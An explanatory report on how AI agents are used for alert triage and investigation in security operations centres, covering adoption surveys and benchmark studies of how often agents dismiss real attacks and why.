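# AI agents in security operations centres: accuracy, oversight and staffing

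## What does a security operations centre do, and which of its tasks do AI agents take on?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, accounts and networks for attacks and responds to the ones it finds. Organisations can staff their own SOC or buy all or part of the service from a managed provider, a company that does this work for many customers. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), the tenth yearly survey by the training company SANS, reports that practically every centre sorts alerts, and that outside firms often cover nights or take the first look before passing anything worrying to in-house staff. SOC teams are usually small. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, describes a team of nine, a common size, that guards a supercomputing facility in Illinois with thousands of servers and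 more than 17,000 active users.

Software companies now sell AI agents for much of this work. An agent here is a language model (the technology behind chatbots) that repeatedly chooses and runs searches or other tools until it reaches a decision. Its usefulness and the harm its mistakes can cause depend on which of the centre's tasks it handles.

### One alert from login to locked account

Suppose an employee's account signs in from Manchester and then, 40 minutes later, from Singapore, which is too soon for anyone to have made the trip. Each login leaves a record of the time, the account and the network address it came from. Security staff call such records telemetry. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects them in one searchable store, along with records from laptops, servers and firewalls.

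Detection rules are standing searches of that store for suspicious patterns. Elastic publishes one for this pattern, *Microsoft Entra ID Impossible Travel Sign-in*, which runs every 30 minutes and checks the previous 90 minutes of logins. A rule of this type can't fire until the second login, so customers of the security vendor Blumira sometimes think its alerts are late. Microsoft's "atypical travel" detection compares the time between two logins with the time the journey would take. It ignores obvious innocent causes, such as VPNs (services that route a person's traffic through another location) and places where colleagues regularly sign in. For a new user, it has a learning period of 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first.

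When a rule matches, an alert enters a queue with a severity rating, and a tier-1 analyst triages it, either dismissing it as harmless or escalating it for deeper investigation. The published Elastic rule lists several harmless explanations: the employee may be on a VPN that exits in Asia, a mobile carrier may be routing the phone's traffic through a distant hub, or the "Singapore" computer may be a virtual desktop in a cloud data centre. The alert could also mean that a phishing kit between the employee and the real login page has captured the session. So the analyst checks who owns the IP address, whether the employee has used it before, and whether they are travelling.

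If none of that settles the matter, the alert goes to a tier 2 analyst, who investigates what the account did after the second login. Blumira's guidance is to look for new mail rules and check what they do, since an intruder can use one to forward or hide the victim's email. If the investigation points to an attack, someone contains it by locking the account, ending its open sessions and perhaps isolating a machine. Tier 3 gets the hardest work. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, assign initial triage to tier 1, incident investigation to tier 2, and threat hunting and forensics to tier 3. Threat hunting is the search for attacks that raised no alert, and forensics is the reconstruction of attacks that succeeded.

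At tier 1, dismissing an alert is riskier than escalating it. Someone more experienced reviews an escalated alert, but a dismissed one may get no further review, as *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out. If the dismissed alert was a real attack, the attack would then continue.

Centres respond to user reports and threat hunting as well as alerts. When Crowley asked centres what triggers a response, 86% named endpoint alerts (those from software on laptops and servers), 78% automated SIEM alerts, 77% reports from users and 63% evidence from threat hunting.

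### Why most alerts are harmless, and why many go unread

Security tools raise alerts when activity matches a suspicious pattern, and legitimate activity often does. Yang and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts from the Illinois centre, covering 2018 to 2022. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of all alerts were connected to a successful attack. Another 49% were what analysts call benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate reason, as with the employee on a VPN. At least 27% came from failed attack attempts.

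Those 0.01% also came in clumps. They amount to more than 11,000 alerts, but the centre recorded only eleven successful attacks in the period. In one of them, in November 2021, an intruder got into a misconfigured database server and used it to attack other machines, which set off more than a thousand alerts, nearly all for the same sort of password guessing. Four of the eleven attacks set off no network alerts. Yang and colleagues counted only network alerts, at one centre with an unusually open network, so the exact percentages will not transfer to a bank or a hospital, though a similar imbalance probably exists there.

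Better rules reduce false positives. Microsoft cut those from its impossible-travel rule by almost 75%, partly by ignoring failed logins and suppressing VPN traffic. But new software adds noise. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that alerts related to AI use rose 685% between February and June 2026, and that 94.1% of them were noise.

Analysts in a user study for *SherAgent* (2026), a system for tracing attacks, needed 10 to 20 minutes per high-severity alert. Respondents to a survey by the vendor Prophet Security put the average investigation at about 75 minutes (*One-Third of Security Alerts Go Uninvestigated as AI Adoption Grows*, 2026). *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI adoption in these centres, puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest environments near 1,000, but notes reports of well over 10,000. Counts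 vary this much partly because there is no agreement on whether to count raw rule matches or only what remains after filtering. At 15 minutes each, 100 alerts take 25 working hours, or about three full shifts, and 1,000 would occupy about 31 analysts for a full shift each.

So centres leave alerts unread. Estimates of how many vary widely:

- Prophet Security's respondents leave 28% uninvestigated.
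- The vendor Dropzone AI's survey gives 55%, according to ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, and only 2% of organisations said they fully investigate every alert.
- A Ponemon Institute study of 649 practitioners, commissioned by the vendor Crogl, implies 63%, since BriefGlance's *AI Overload* (2026) reports that teams investigate 37% of each day's alerts.
- The vendor Vectra AI also arrives at 63%, from 1,450 security professionals, as reported in Techzine's *AI redt SOC-teams niet van ruis op de lijn*.

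All four companies sell products that promise to reduce the number of alerts, so the general direction of their figures is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. How analysts cope with the alerts matters as much as how many there are. Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts suppressing all alerts from noisy rules and skimming alerts by severity. In Prophet Security's survey, 40% said that their organisation had switched off detection rules, or considered it, because it lacked the people to handle the results. Skimming by severity could lead analysts to miss an alert like the one about the Manchester employee. Palo Alto Networks' *Impossible traveler*, another vendor's rule for the same pattern on VPN connections, is rated "low".

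### The four outcomes of triage

Triage either escalates or dismisses each alert, which may or may not come from a real attack, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Alert from a real attack | Alert from harmless activity |
|---|---|---|
| **Escalated** | Caught attack (true positive) | False alarm (false positive) |
| **Dismissed** | Missed attack (false negative) | Correct dismissal (true negative) |

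The table gives three measures. *Recall* is the share of attack alerts that triage escalates (caught attacks divided by the total of the left-hand column). *Precision* is the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks (caught attacks divided by the total of the top row). The *base rate* is the share of all alerts that are real attacks (the total of the left-hand column divided by all alerts). It describes the workload and doesn't depend on who or what does the triage.

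In a hypothetical example, a centre receives 1,000 alerts in a day and 10 come from attacks, so the base rate is 1%. An analyst escalates 40 alerts, 8 of which are real attacks. Recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and precision is 8 out of 40, or 20%. Research papers often give the false-negative rate instead of recall. The false-negative rate is the share of attacks missed, here 20%. Plain accuracy is nearly useless, because an analyst who dismissed all 1,000 alerts unread would be right 99% of the time. Low base rates also make it harder for a centre to measure its own agent's performance.

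These figures mean little without a definition of "attack". The base rate in the Illinois data is 0.01% if only successful break-ins count, but at least 27% if failed attempts count too. An agent that escalates every failed password guess therefore looks diligent under the broader definition and hopeless under the narrower one.

### Playbooks, assistants and agents

Centres automated parts of this work long before language models. Most keep playbooks, which are written procedures for handling and escalating a given type of alert, and software known as SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) can carry out the routine ones. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), official guidance on setting up such systems, treats the risks of automating as one of the challenges. The Illinois centre uses a simple form of fixed automation. Since 2020,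 a special router there has blocked the network addresses behind some alerts in real time, with no human involved.

For the Manchester login, an automated playbook might look up the second address, compare it with the company's VPN ranges, and lock the account if the address is unknown and the user is an administrator. Somebody wrote those steps in advance and they are the same every time, so the playbook misses any evidence its author did not think to include. Tsegai and colleagues make the same criticism of older machine-learning systems for alerts, whose fixed pipelines do not choose what further evidence to fetch when the case is unclear.

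A chat assistant is more flexible but responds only when an analyst asks it something. The analyst might ask for a summary of a user's logins over the past month, then ask a follow-up question. Microsoft Security Copilot and Exabeam Copilot are examples. Brett Candon, a vice-president at Dropzone AI, told ITPro that such tools can work only as fast as the people using them, and that British firms in his company's survey reported the highest AI adoption and the lowest share of alerts investigated. Dropzone AI sells an alternative to these assistants, but his point about human speed holds regardless.

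An agent chooses its own next step after receiving an alert. If the alert is about a login from Singapore, the agent might search the login history, find that the session created a mail rule, read the rule, and then check whether the same address had accessed other accounts. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes five levels of autonomy, from a single answer to a single request up to continuous planning and learning. The relevant distinction here is between level 2, where a system uses tools according to preset logic, and level 3, where it plans, acts and revises with little oversight.

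Commercial products often blur that distinction. Tim Leehealey, co-founder of the vendor Strike48, told Infosecurity Magazine that the teams that achieve real autonomy break the work into narrow jobs and fixed workflow steps. A product sold as an agent may therefore be mostly a playbook that uses a language model for judgements at a few points.

### What the agents do

Gathering context is the least controversial task, and it takes up much of an analyst's day. ITPro's *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* reports a survey by the network-security firm ExtraHop, which found that reactive triage and manual data gathering took up 68% of analysts' time. Agents can also reach evidence outside the security tools. A SANS Institute product briefing describes how Dropzone AI's agent checks Google or Microsoft calendars for travel plans and messages the employee on Slack or Teams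 to ask about a suspicious login. In the Manchester case, these checks might settle the question in a minute, provided the person answering on Slack is the employee and not the intruder.

Triage is the task buyers most want to automate. In Strike48's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), a survey of 100 security leaders, 60% named alert triage and prioritisation as a task they would want to automate first. Vectra AI's respondents also most wanted help with triage, ahead of investigations and reporting.

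Investigation extends the same loop from deciding whether activity is suspicious to working out what happened and which machines were affected. In Dropzone AI's survey, 39% said they use AI for autonomous investigations. Report writing is a natural next step, since the searches have already produced the material for it. Ndichu and colleagues list incident summaries and draft playbooks among the uses of language models.

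In threat hunting, the agent starts without an alert and searches telemetry for signs of attacks that no rule caught, such as the four attacks that left no trace in the Illinois network alerts. Prophet Security sells continuous hunting as part of its platform, along with investigation and detection rule tuning.

In containment, an agent changes systems instead of only reading data from them. Centres differ considerably in how much they let an agent do without asking. Some teams in a survey by the threat-intelligence company Flashpoint had agents blocking network addresses and updating blocklists, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*. Candon describes Dropzone AI's agent as read-only.

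### How many centres use agents

Most of the adoption figures come from companies that sell security products or services. Strike48, a brand of Devo Technology, sells a platform that combines log search with agents. Dropzone AI and Prophet Security sell agents that investigate alerts, and Vectra AI sells threat detection that includes an "AI Analyst". BetaNews' *87 percent of organizations are turning to AI-powered SOC tools* reports a survey by Gurucul, which also sells security software. Foresite, which runs Google's security platform for its customers, cites a figure from the analyst firm Omdia in its press release *As Enterprises Rush to Autonomous Security* (2026). SANS sells training rather than agents, but vendors sponsor its survey.

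| Survey | Who answered | What counts as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectra AI, in Techzine | 1,450 security professionals | AI agents or assistants, to any degree | 95% |
| SANS, by Crowley | 444 practitioners | Any AI or machine-learning tool | 79% |
| Strike48, second half of 2026, in Infosecurity Magazine | 534 security and IT leaders | Agents deployed in the SOC | 74% |
| Omdia, in Foresite's release | Organisations with a SOC | Agentic AI deployed | 52% |
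| Prophet Security | 250 IT and security professionals | AI in day-to-day SOC work | 40% |
| Dropzone AI, in ITPro | Security leaders | AI in full production | 39% |
| SANS, by Crowley | 444 practitioners | AI in a defined workflow | 36% |
| Strike48, May 2026, by Strike48 | 100 security leaders | Agents in production | 36% |
| Gurucul, in BetaNews | Over 700 security leaders | AI across core detection and response | 31% |
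| Flashpoint, in Infosecurity Magazine | Security teams | Agentic AI in active use | 25% |

Wording explains much of the spread in these figures. In answer to the same SANS question, 36% of respondents have AI in a defined workflow and another 43% use it outside one. The combined 79% therefore includes analysts who paste a log entry into a chatbot. Gurucul's 87% includes respondents who are still piloting or evaluating AI, and without them the figure is 31%. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) raises the possibility that some of its respondents misidentified the types of AI in their own tools.

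Survey results also depend on who answers. SOC analysts were the largest group in the SANS sample, while Strike48 surveyed leaders. In SANS data, 59% of security leaders say management pays close attention to hiring and keeping SOC staff, compared with 32% of practitioners, which suggests that the two groups see their workplaces differently.

Strike48's figure for agent deployment rose from 36% to 74% in about half a year, but this is a weak basis for a trend because the two surveys sampled different people. The May sample consisted of chief information security officers, their deputies and security directors, while the later one also included IT leaders, at organisations with 200 or more employees in Britain, Canada and the United States. The questions may have differed too, because the May announcement refers to agents "running in production for a single use case" and the later figure covers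 any deployment. Flashpoint reported in October that a quarter of teams were actively using agents. The rise is too large to be chance alone, since even a random sample of 100 would put the May figure within about nine points either way. Some of it is probably real growth, but nobody can say how much.

A cautious estimate is that most centres now use AI somewhere and that between a quarter and a half use agents regularly. Strike48's later figure falls outside this range. Vectra AI's respondents estimated that AI does an average of 17% of their work, although 95% of them use agents or assistants in some form.

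## How does an agent investigate an alert, and why does it dismiss real attacks?

An agent investigates an alert by repeatedly searching and reading the results until it can decide. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov built a simple version in which every step is visible (*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, 2026).

The system starts from an alert that reads "Suspicious behaviour" and a short summary of the network activity around a web server. A language model plans the searches. It chooses up to four ready-made queries, such as one that ranks addresses by the number of alerts they triggered, and keywords to look for in the server's text logs. It may also write one database query of its own. Ordinary software then runs the searches. A second call to the model summarises the results, and a third classifies the alert as malicious, benign or uncertain, or sends the case back for one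 more round. In one run, the searches found 286 failed logins for a single user, daryl, all from one address, and the model classified the alert as malicious.

Eilertsen and colleagues ran four small models 100 times each on logs from an attack on the server and 100 times each on logs from a quiet period. When the models saw only the alert and the summary of network activity, none called the attack malicious in any run, and one (Gemma 3) called it benign every time. With the loop, they called it malicious in 81% to 100% of runs and benign in 4% at most. The test used one attack and an invented alert, so the percentages won't carry over to a real centre. But the verdict prompt was the same with and without the loop, so the improvement came from gathering and summarising evidence.

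The "uncertain" verdict helped as well. GPT-5-mini caught the attack in every run, but it answered "uncertain" in all 100 runs on the quiet logs. A triage agent saves work only by dismissing alerts, and GPT-5-mini dismissed none of the harmless ones, so an analyst would still have had to look at them all.

### Five strategies, 1,247 alerts

ALERT-BENCH, a test that Tsegai and colleagues published in October 2026, requires the agent to dismiss or escalate each alert, with no "uncertain" option. They replayed four days of recorded telemetry, including a staged attack campaign, into a working SIEM, whose detection rules raised alerts as they would in a real centre. They determined the correct answer for each alert by matching it to a record of what the attackers did, and did not show the agents these answers. The sample has 1,247 alerts, of which 225 (18%) came from attacks.

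The agent starts with one alert and must decide what else to look at. It has four search tools, which fetch related alerts, follow a user or network address through the security records, count alerts over a period, and look for spikes or rare combinations. Tsegai and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, with five common strategies.

| Strategy | How it works | Searches allowed | Attack alerts missed |
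|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches and decides in one pass | 3 | 91 (40.4%) |
| ReAct | Reasons about each result before choosing the next search | 5 | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 15 | 122 (54.2%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 7 | 115 (51.1%) |
| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | Investigates, writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 10 | 158 (70.2%) |

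(The counts for ReAct and Self-Refine follow from totals and scores that Tsegai and colleagues report.)

Direct-Prompt, the simplest strategy, did best, and CoVe, the most expensive, did worst. Direct-Prompt used about 5,000 tokens per alert (tokens are the small chunks of text by which vendors charge for models), while CoVe used about 33,000. On F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which ranges from 0 to 1, Direct-Prompt scored 0.744 and CoVe 0.371. Judging from its scores, Direct-Prompt raised only one false alarm but missed 91 attack alerts. Most centres would prefer many false alarms and very few missed attacks.

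The evidence needed to do better was mostly available. All five strategies missed the same 26 attack alerts, but each of the other 199 was escalated by at least one strategy. Escalating an alert whenever any of the five does would catch 88% of the attack alerts, but it would also raise 143 false alarms and require five investigations per alert.

An agent can miss some of an attack's alerts and still flag the attack to an analyst. All 225 attack alerts come from one campaign, and Direct-Prompt escalated 134 of them, so an analyst would have seen the campaign flagged many times. The miss rates matter more for an attack that sets off only one or two alerts, like the login from Singapore.

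### Empty searches

Suppose an agent looking into the Manchester employee searches the VPN logs for a full email address, but those logs record people by a short username. The search would find nothing even if the employee had used the VPN, so the empty result doesn't show whether the login was innocent.

The agents in ALERT-BENCH tended to dismiss attack alerts when their searches found no records. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts (69 of 70) when none of its searches returned a record and 30.3% (47 of 155) when at least one did. The corresponding rates were 96.2% and 37.6% for Self-Refine, and 80.0% and 27.6% for Direct-Prompt. Every strategy except Direct-Prompt dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when it found no records.

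Across all five strategies, investigations that found no records led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 wrong ones. About 18.4% of the dismissed alerts were therefore attacks, almost the same as the base rate of 18%, so dismissing alerts at random would have been wrong about as often. Finding no records seems to have provided practically no information about whether an alert was harmless, yet the agents dismissed alerts because of it. This habit appears reliable because most alerts are harmless, and it would appear even more reliable in a real centre with a much lower base rate.

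Tsegai and colleagues found that ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, and 11.9% after two empty results. This association may partly reflect that attacks which leave few records are harder for anyone to recognise. Some of Tsegai and colleagues' other results suggest that the searches themselves also matter. On the 120 attack alerts where both strategies found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct 79, so the two lead to similar judgements once there are records to assess. ReAct found no records more often, and repeated poor searches can lead an agent to drop a correct suspicion.

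Empty searches don't explain all the misses, because 391 of the 602 happened after at least one search had returned something. Evidence from other tests is mixed. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave the agent the relevant evidence along with the alert, and GPT-5 caught 48 of 50 attack alerts in one set. This suggests that retrieval is the main problem, though the model was newer and the alerts were different. *APTInvestBench* (2026) had eleven models investigate intrusions with full telemetry and then with less of it, and checked which of the attackers' actions the final reports could still support. With only endpoint records left, 72.7% of the lost support was due to searches that hadn't returned enough evidence. In the other 27.3%, the agent had retrieved the evidence but left it out of its report. Under a tiered scheme for retaining logs, that second share rose to 55.6%.

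### Self-review

In ALERT-BENCH, asking a model to check its own work, a popular way to reduce errors, made its decisions less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. CoVe changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 correct ones wrong.

Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. CoVe's review instead reduced the number of attack alerts it caught from 121, which was more than ReAct caught, to 67. CoVe was the worst strategy in the study, but it would have ranked near the middle without its review step.

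In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the agent had fetched no new record and was only rereading the same evidence along with its own earlier reasoning. That fits *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), which describes correction without outside feedback as fundamentally limited. In its tests, weaker models fixed their own mistakes 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, perhaps because the errors a strong model still makes are deeper. By contrast, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that self-correction improved results on its benchmark both with and without outside sources, although the gains were steadier with them.

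The two findings may be compatible with ALERT-BENCH. A model can often fix a mistake in its reasoning by going over it again. But in triage, the agent often lacks a log record that it never fetched, and rereading can't supply it.

### Effort before dismissal

Agents did not consistently work harder before dismissing an alert than before escalating it under any of the five strategies, even though dismissal ends the investigation. The number of searches before a dismissal was between 0.86 and 1.25 times the number before an escalation.

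Agents generally made fewer searches that returned records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, when they should have made more. ReAct averaged 0.92 such searches before dismissing and 1.24 before escalating, and CoVe averaged 1.68 and 2.55. Only Direct-Prompt showed no difference. This overlaps with the empty-search problem, since an agent that dismisses alerts when it finds nothing will have found less before its dismissals. But it is also a design flaw, because none of the five strategies makes it harder to dismiss an alert than to escalate it.

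### AIDA: a claim, a challenger and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed an alternative, Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis (AIDA), to avoid these failures. It splits the work among four components. In one test case, AIDA investigated an alert for a successful mail login by a user called rebecca.blake from an address inside the company. The login was harmless.

1. The Strategist, a language model, decides what evidence it needs and asks for it, with up to five searches in a round. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs the searches and writes the results into a log that later steps can add to but never overwrite. It records an empty search and a failed search as different things.
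2. The Strategist then has to commit to a written claim and cite the evidence for it. Here it found seven logins in three minutes, thought they looked scripted, and proposed with 95% confidence that the alert was a real attack.
3. The Adversary, in a separate context, sees the claim and the evidence but none of the Strategist's reasoning. It may object that the evidence contradicts the claim, or that some specific piece of evidence is missing. In this case it pointed out that there were no failed logins and none from outside, and that a mail program reconnecting would look just the same.
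4. The Judge weighs the claim and the challenge against the evidence. It can give a verdict, or order another round and name what to look for, up to three rounds in all. It dismissed the alert.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To dismiss one, it needs either a positive reason to think the activity is harmless or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. For the Manchester employee, a confirmed business trip or a known company VPN address would be enough to dismiss the alert, but "no other suspicious activity found" shouldn't be.

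On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and raised 12 false alarms. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, against 8.5% to 14.0% for the five strategies, but most of the additional alerts were attacks that the others had dismissed. Ten of its attack investigations included a search that returned nothing, compared with 97 to 208 for the other strategies. It made an average of 4.79 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents, or about $109 a day for a centre with 1,000 daily alerts. CoVe costs nearly the same.

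### What cut the misses

Most of the evidence suggests that AIDA's debate, its most distinctive feature, did not cause the fall in missed attacks. Tsegai and colleagues ran reduced versions of AIDA on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them from attacks. With the Strategist deciding alone, the system caught 50 of the 54 and raised 5 false alarms. The full design also caught 50 and raised 1 false alarm, but used more than five times as many tokens.

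In the main test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly removing a false alarm, as with rebecca.blake. It never overruled the Strategist's proposal to dismiss a real attack. With GPT-4.1, the Judge settled every case in the first round, although a further round was allowed. Which agent makes the final decision seems to matter, because giving it to the Adversary raised false alarms in the 300-alert test from 1 to 9. But separating the roles improved precision, not recall.

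So it probably came from how the Strategist searches and the instructions in its prompt. The prompt describes missing an attack as the worse mistake and instructs the model to try other search terms and time windows when a search returns nothing. It also includes the guidance that for scanning and reconnaissance (an attacker's first look around for weaknesses), the alert is often the only signal, and finding nothing else "is not evidence the alert is benign".

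Tsegai and colleagues print AIDA's prompts but not those of the five strategies, and they didn't test plain ReAct with the Strategist's instructions. That test would be cheap and would help show how much of the gap comes from the instructions. If adding them closed most of the gap, a centre could get most of the benefit from a few paragraphs of instructions, without paying for a debate on every alert.

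### Does the result hold elsewhere?

A more awkward problem is that nearly all of the 225 attack alerts come from two kinds of activity. Directory enumeration, in which the attacker requests a long list of web addresses to see which exist, accounts for 126, and scanning a WordPress site for known weaknesses accounts for 94. Two detection rules, both for web requests that the server had rejected, produced 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless alerts in the sample.

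A one-line instruction to escalate everything from those two rules would therefore have caught 220 of the 225 attack alerts with no false alarms, which beats AIDA on both counts. Nobody could have written that instruction without seeing the answers, so AIDA's score is still meaningful. But the comparison suggests that much of the test measures whether an agent treats web scanning as worth escalating, and AIDA's prompt is nearly explicit that it should. Any server on the open internet is scanned constantly, and a centre that counts only successful break-ins as attacks might accept an agent dismissing those scans.

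AIDA caught one of the five other attack alerts. It missed all three from service scanning and one of the two in which the intruder gained administrator rights, the sort of step a centre most needs to hear about. Five alerts are far too few to estimate a miss rate. Three of AIDA's seven misses in total had log lines identical to harmless ones, so it couldn't have told them apart from the alert text alone.

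Tsegai and colleagues tested AIDA on the same alerts they had used to design it. They studied how the five strategies failed on these 1,247 alerts, built AIDA to avoid those failures, and adjusted its prompts on 170 separate alerts from the same four days. They fixed the prompts before the final test, which helps, but the design had already been fitted to this network and this campaign.

The paper's best answer to this is a test on a second scenario from the same family of datasets, with a more varied attack that included password cracking and data theft. Of the 337 alerts, 20 came from the attack. With the same prompts as before, AIDA caught 19 of them and raised 2 false alarms. This is encouraging, but with only 20 attack alerts, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 99%. AIDA missed the remaining alert because of another retrieval failure. The Strategist searched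 for a web address that appeared only once in a scan and found nothing but the original alert, and neither the Adversary nor the Judge flagged the search as too narrow. The five strategies were not tested on this scenario, so it doesn't show whether AIDA improves on them.

The choice of model matters at least as much as the design. On the 300-alert subset, AIDA got the same scores with Qwen3.5 9B, an open model small enough to run on a centre's own hardware, as with GPT-4.1, including an F1 of 0.952. Four other open models, three of them much larger, scored between 0.098 and 0.777. Gemma4 31B caught every attack, but more than a third of its escalations were false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B caught almost none of the attacks. A centre that adopts the architecture with a different model should test the combination from scratch.

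### Other multi-agent designs

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that, like AIDA, divides the work. One agent coordinates, another decides which kinds of investigation fit the alert, specialised agents gather the evidence for each, and a last one writes the verdict. The investigation for impossible travel leads to escalation only if the two logins are more than 500 miles apart. The system escalates the alert if any single investigation supports escalation, which is another way of making dismissal harder.

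CORTEX has one clear advantage over ALERT-BENCH as evidence: it uses several thousand alerts from real centres, covering more than ten types of case. Compared with a single agent using the same tools, CORTEX raised F1 on alerts that needed action from 0.66 to 0.78 and cut the false-positive rate from 24.9% to 14.2%. It also took 152 seconds per alert instead of 45 and used nearly six times as many tokens.

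It is unclear whether the agent misses fewer attacks. Wei and colleagues list recall among their measures but leave it out of their results tables, and fewer false alarms alone could account for much of the rise in F1. The agent was also graded against the outcomes of the original investigations, so if the human analysts dismissed a real attack, the agent would be marked correct for dismissing it too. Several of the paper's authors work for Fluency Security, a vendor.

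*LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that architecture is decisive with newer models. The researchers, who work for Legion Security, another company in this market, built simulated firms with hundreds of thousands of logged events and planted 74 kinds of attack in them. They tested five designs with GPT-5.5, including a plain agent, an agent with a critic that reviewed its draft report and sent it back to investigate further, and a team of specialists under a coordinator.

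All five performed similarly. They found 82% to 88% of the indicators of compromise (the addresses, domains and so on that belonged to the attack), and 61% to 72% of the indicators they reported were correct. With four other models on one simulated firm, the team of specialists stood out by finding 94% to 100% of the indicators, but 15% to 60% of what it reported was wrong.

Every case in LEGION is a real attack, so it can't show how often an agent would dismiss one, but it does show which attacks agents investigate least thoroughly. The agents did worst when nothing clearly stood out. In one such case, an invoice fraud that unfolded over weeks of ordinary-looking email, they reached between 38% and 75% of the conclusions that a competent investigator should. They also struggled with employees who stole data using their own valid accounts. ALERT-BENCH's main scenario includes a noisy web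 scan but no attacks as inconspicuous as these.

### A newer model, and a limit on what it may dismiss

GPT-4.1 is old, and a current model might close fewer attack alerts, but nobody seems to have rerun the five strategies on a leading 2026 model. The closest work is a single-author study, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), which tested Google's Gemini 4 on a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure.

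Canale counted attacks as well as alerts. The simulated detection system had raised at least one alert for 39 attacks. Gemini 4 read each alert along with up to 25 of the events behind it and background on the people and machines involved. It closed 21 of the 59 alerts that showed it an attack, which left 12 of the 39 attacks with no alert for an analyst to see. False alarms fell from 32.7 a day to 3.3. When Gemini 4 could run its own searches, it closed 18 of 46 attack alerts and left 9 of the 39 attacks without an alert, but it let through 9.3 false alarms a day.

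Gemini 4, a much newer model, closed about 36% of the attack alerts it saw, close to the 40% that Direct-Prompt missed with GPT-4.1. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the attacks differ, Canale's are simulated, and Gemini 4 ran at a low reasoning setting and may well do better at a higher one. Still, the result suggests that the problem isn't limited to one old model.

This also makes it harder to explain why the model dismisses real attacks. In the version without searches, the model was given the evidence, so it had no empty search results to misread. Every event it cited was real, but it judged these signs of an attack harmless.

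Canale's remedy resembles AIDA's stricter standard for dismissal, but ordinary code enforces it. Alerts above a certain risk score go straight to analysts. The model may close other alerts only if its stated confidence is at least 90%. Canale also improved the detection stage so that evidence of one attack spreads across the alerts for all the people and machines involved.

This pipeline detected 127 attacks over three simulated periods. The rules sent 102 of them to analysts regardless of Gemini 4's verdict, and Gemini 4 dismissed none of the 25 left to it. It did close 109 alerts that showed attack activity, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. Most of the gain came from the better detection stage. In one of the periods, the same model kept 37% of all attacks with the simple version and 67% with the improved one. The limits on closing alerts kept four attacks from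 being dismissed and added 2.5 false alarms a day. When Canale ran the finished pipeline on three new periods, Gemini 4 dismissed four attacks, two of them of types that the detection rules hadn't been tuned for.

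## How do models score on other tests of security analysis?

Published scores on other tests run from 98% down to under 4%. The tests use different measures, but much of the gap comes from how much of the investigation the test does for the model. Some tests ask questions about an incident that is already known to have happened. Others supply an alert along with the evidence and ask whether it is real. The hardest supply only raw logs, with no alert to start from. (ALERT-BENCH falls in between, since its agents get an alert but have to find the evidence themselves.)

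### Questions about a known incident

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* introduced SIABench in March 2026, a test with 229 questions about 25 incidents. The incidents come from free exercises on sites that train junior analysts, and they involve network recordings, copies of computers' memory, malware and phishing emails. The agent has a command line, can install forensic tools, and works through the questions one at a time. The researchers tested eleven models, and the table shows six of them. The last three columns are shares of all questions.

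| Model | Questions answered, average per incident | Incidents fully solved | Wrong answer | Gave up | Ran out of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.7% | 8 of 25 | 11.5% | 1.6% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5 | 80.7% | 5 of 25 | 14.9% | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.0% | 4 of 25 | 23.6% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 57.9% | 3 of 25 | 19.2% | 25.8% | 0.4% |
| o3-mini | 41.1% | 1 of 25 | 58.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
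| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 0 of 25 | 23.1% | 8.3% | 62.9% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet got more than four questions in five right but completed fewer than a third of the incidents. Multiplying the probabilities explains most of this gap. Incidents average about nine questions. If a model has an independent 81.7% chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting all nine right is 0.817⁹, or about 16%, which would be four incidents out of 25. It would need to get 92.6% of questions right to complete half of all nine-question incidents, and 98.8% to complete nine in ten.

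Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved eight incidents rather than four because its errors were concentrated in certain incidents. It answered all ten questions in the hard network incident but only a third of the 15 in the hard memory incident. Questions also depend on earlier ones, so a model that can't extract a malicious PDF from a network recording will also fail every later question about what the PDF did.

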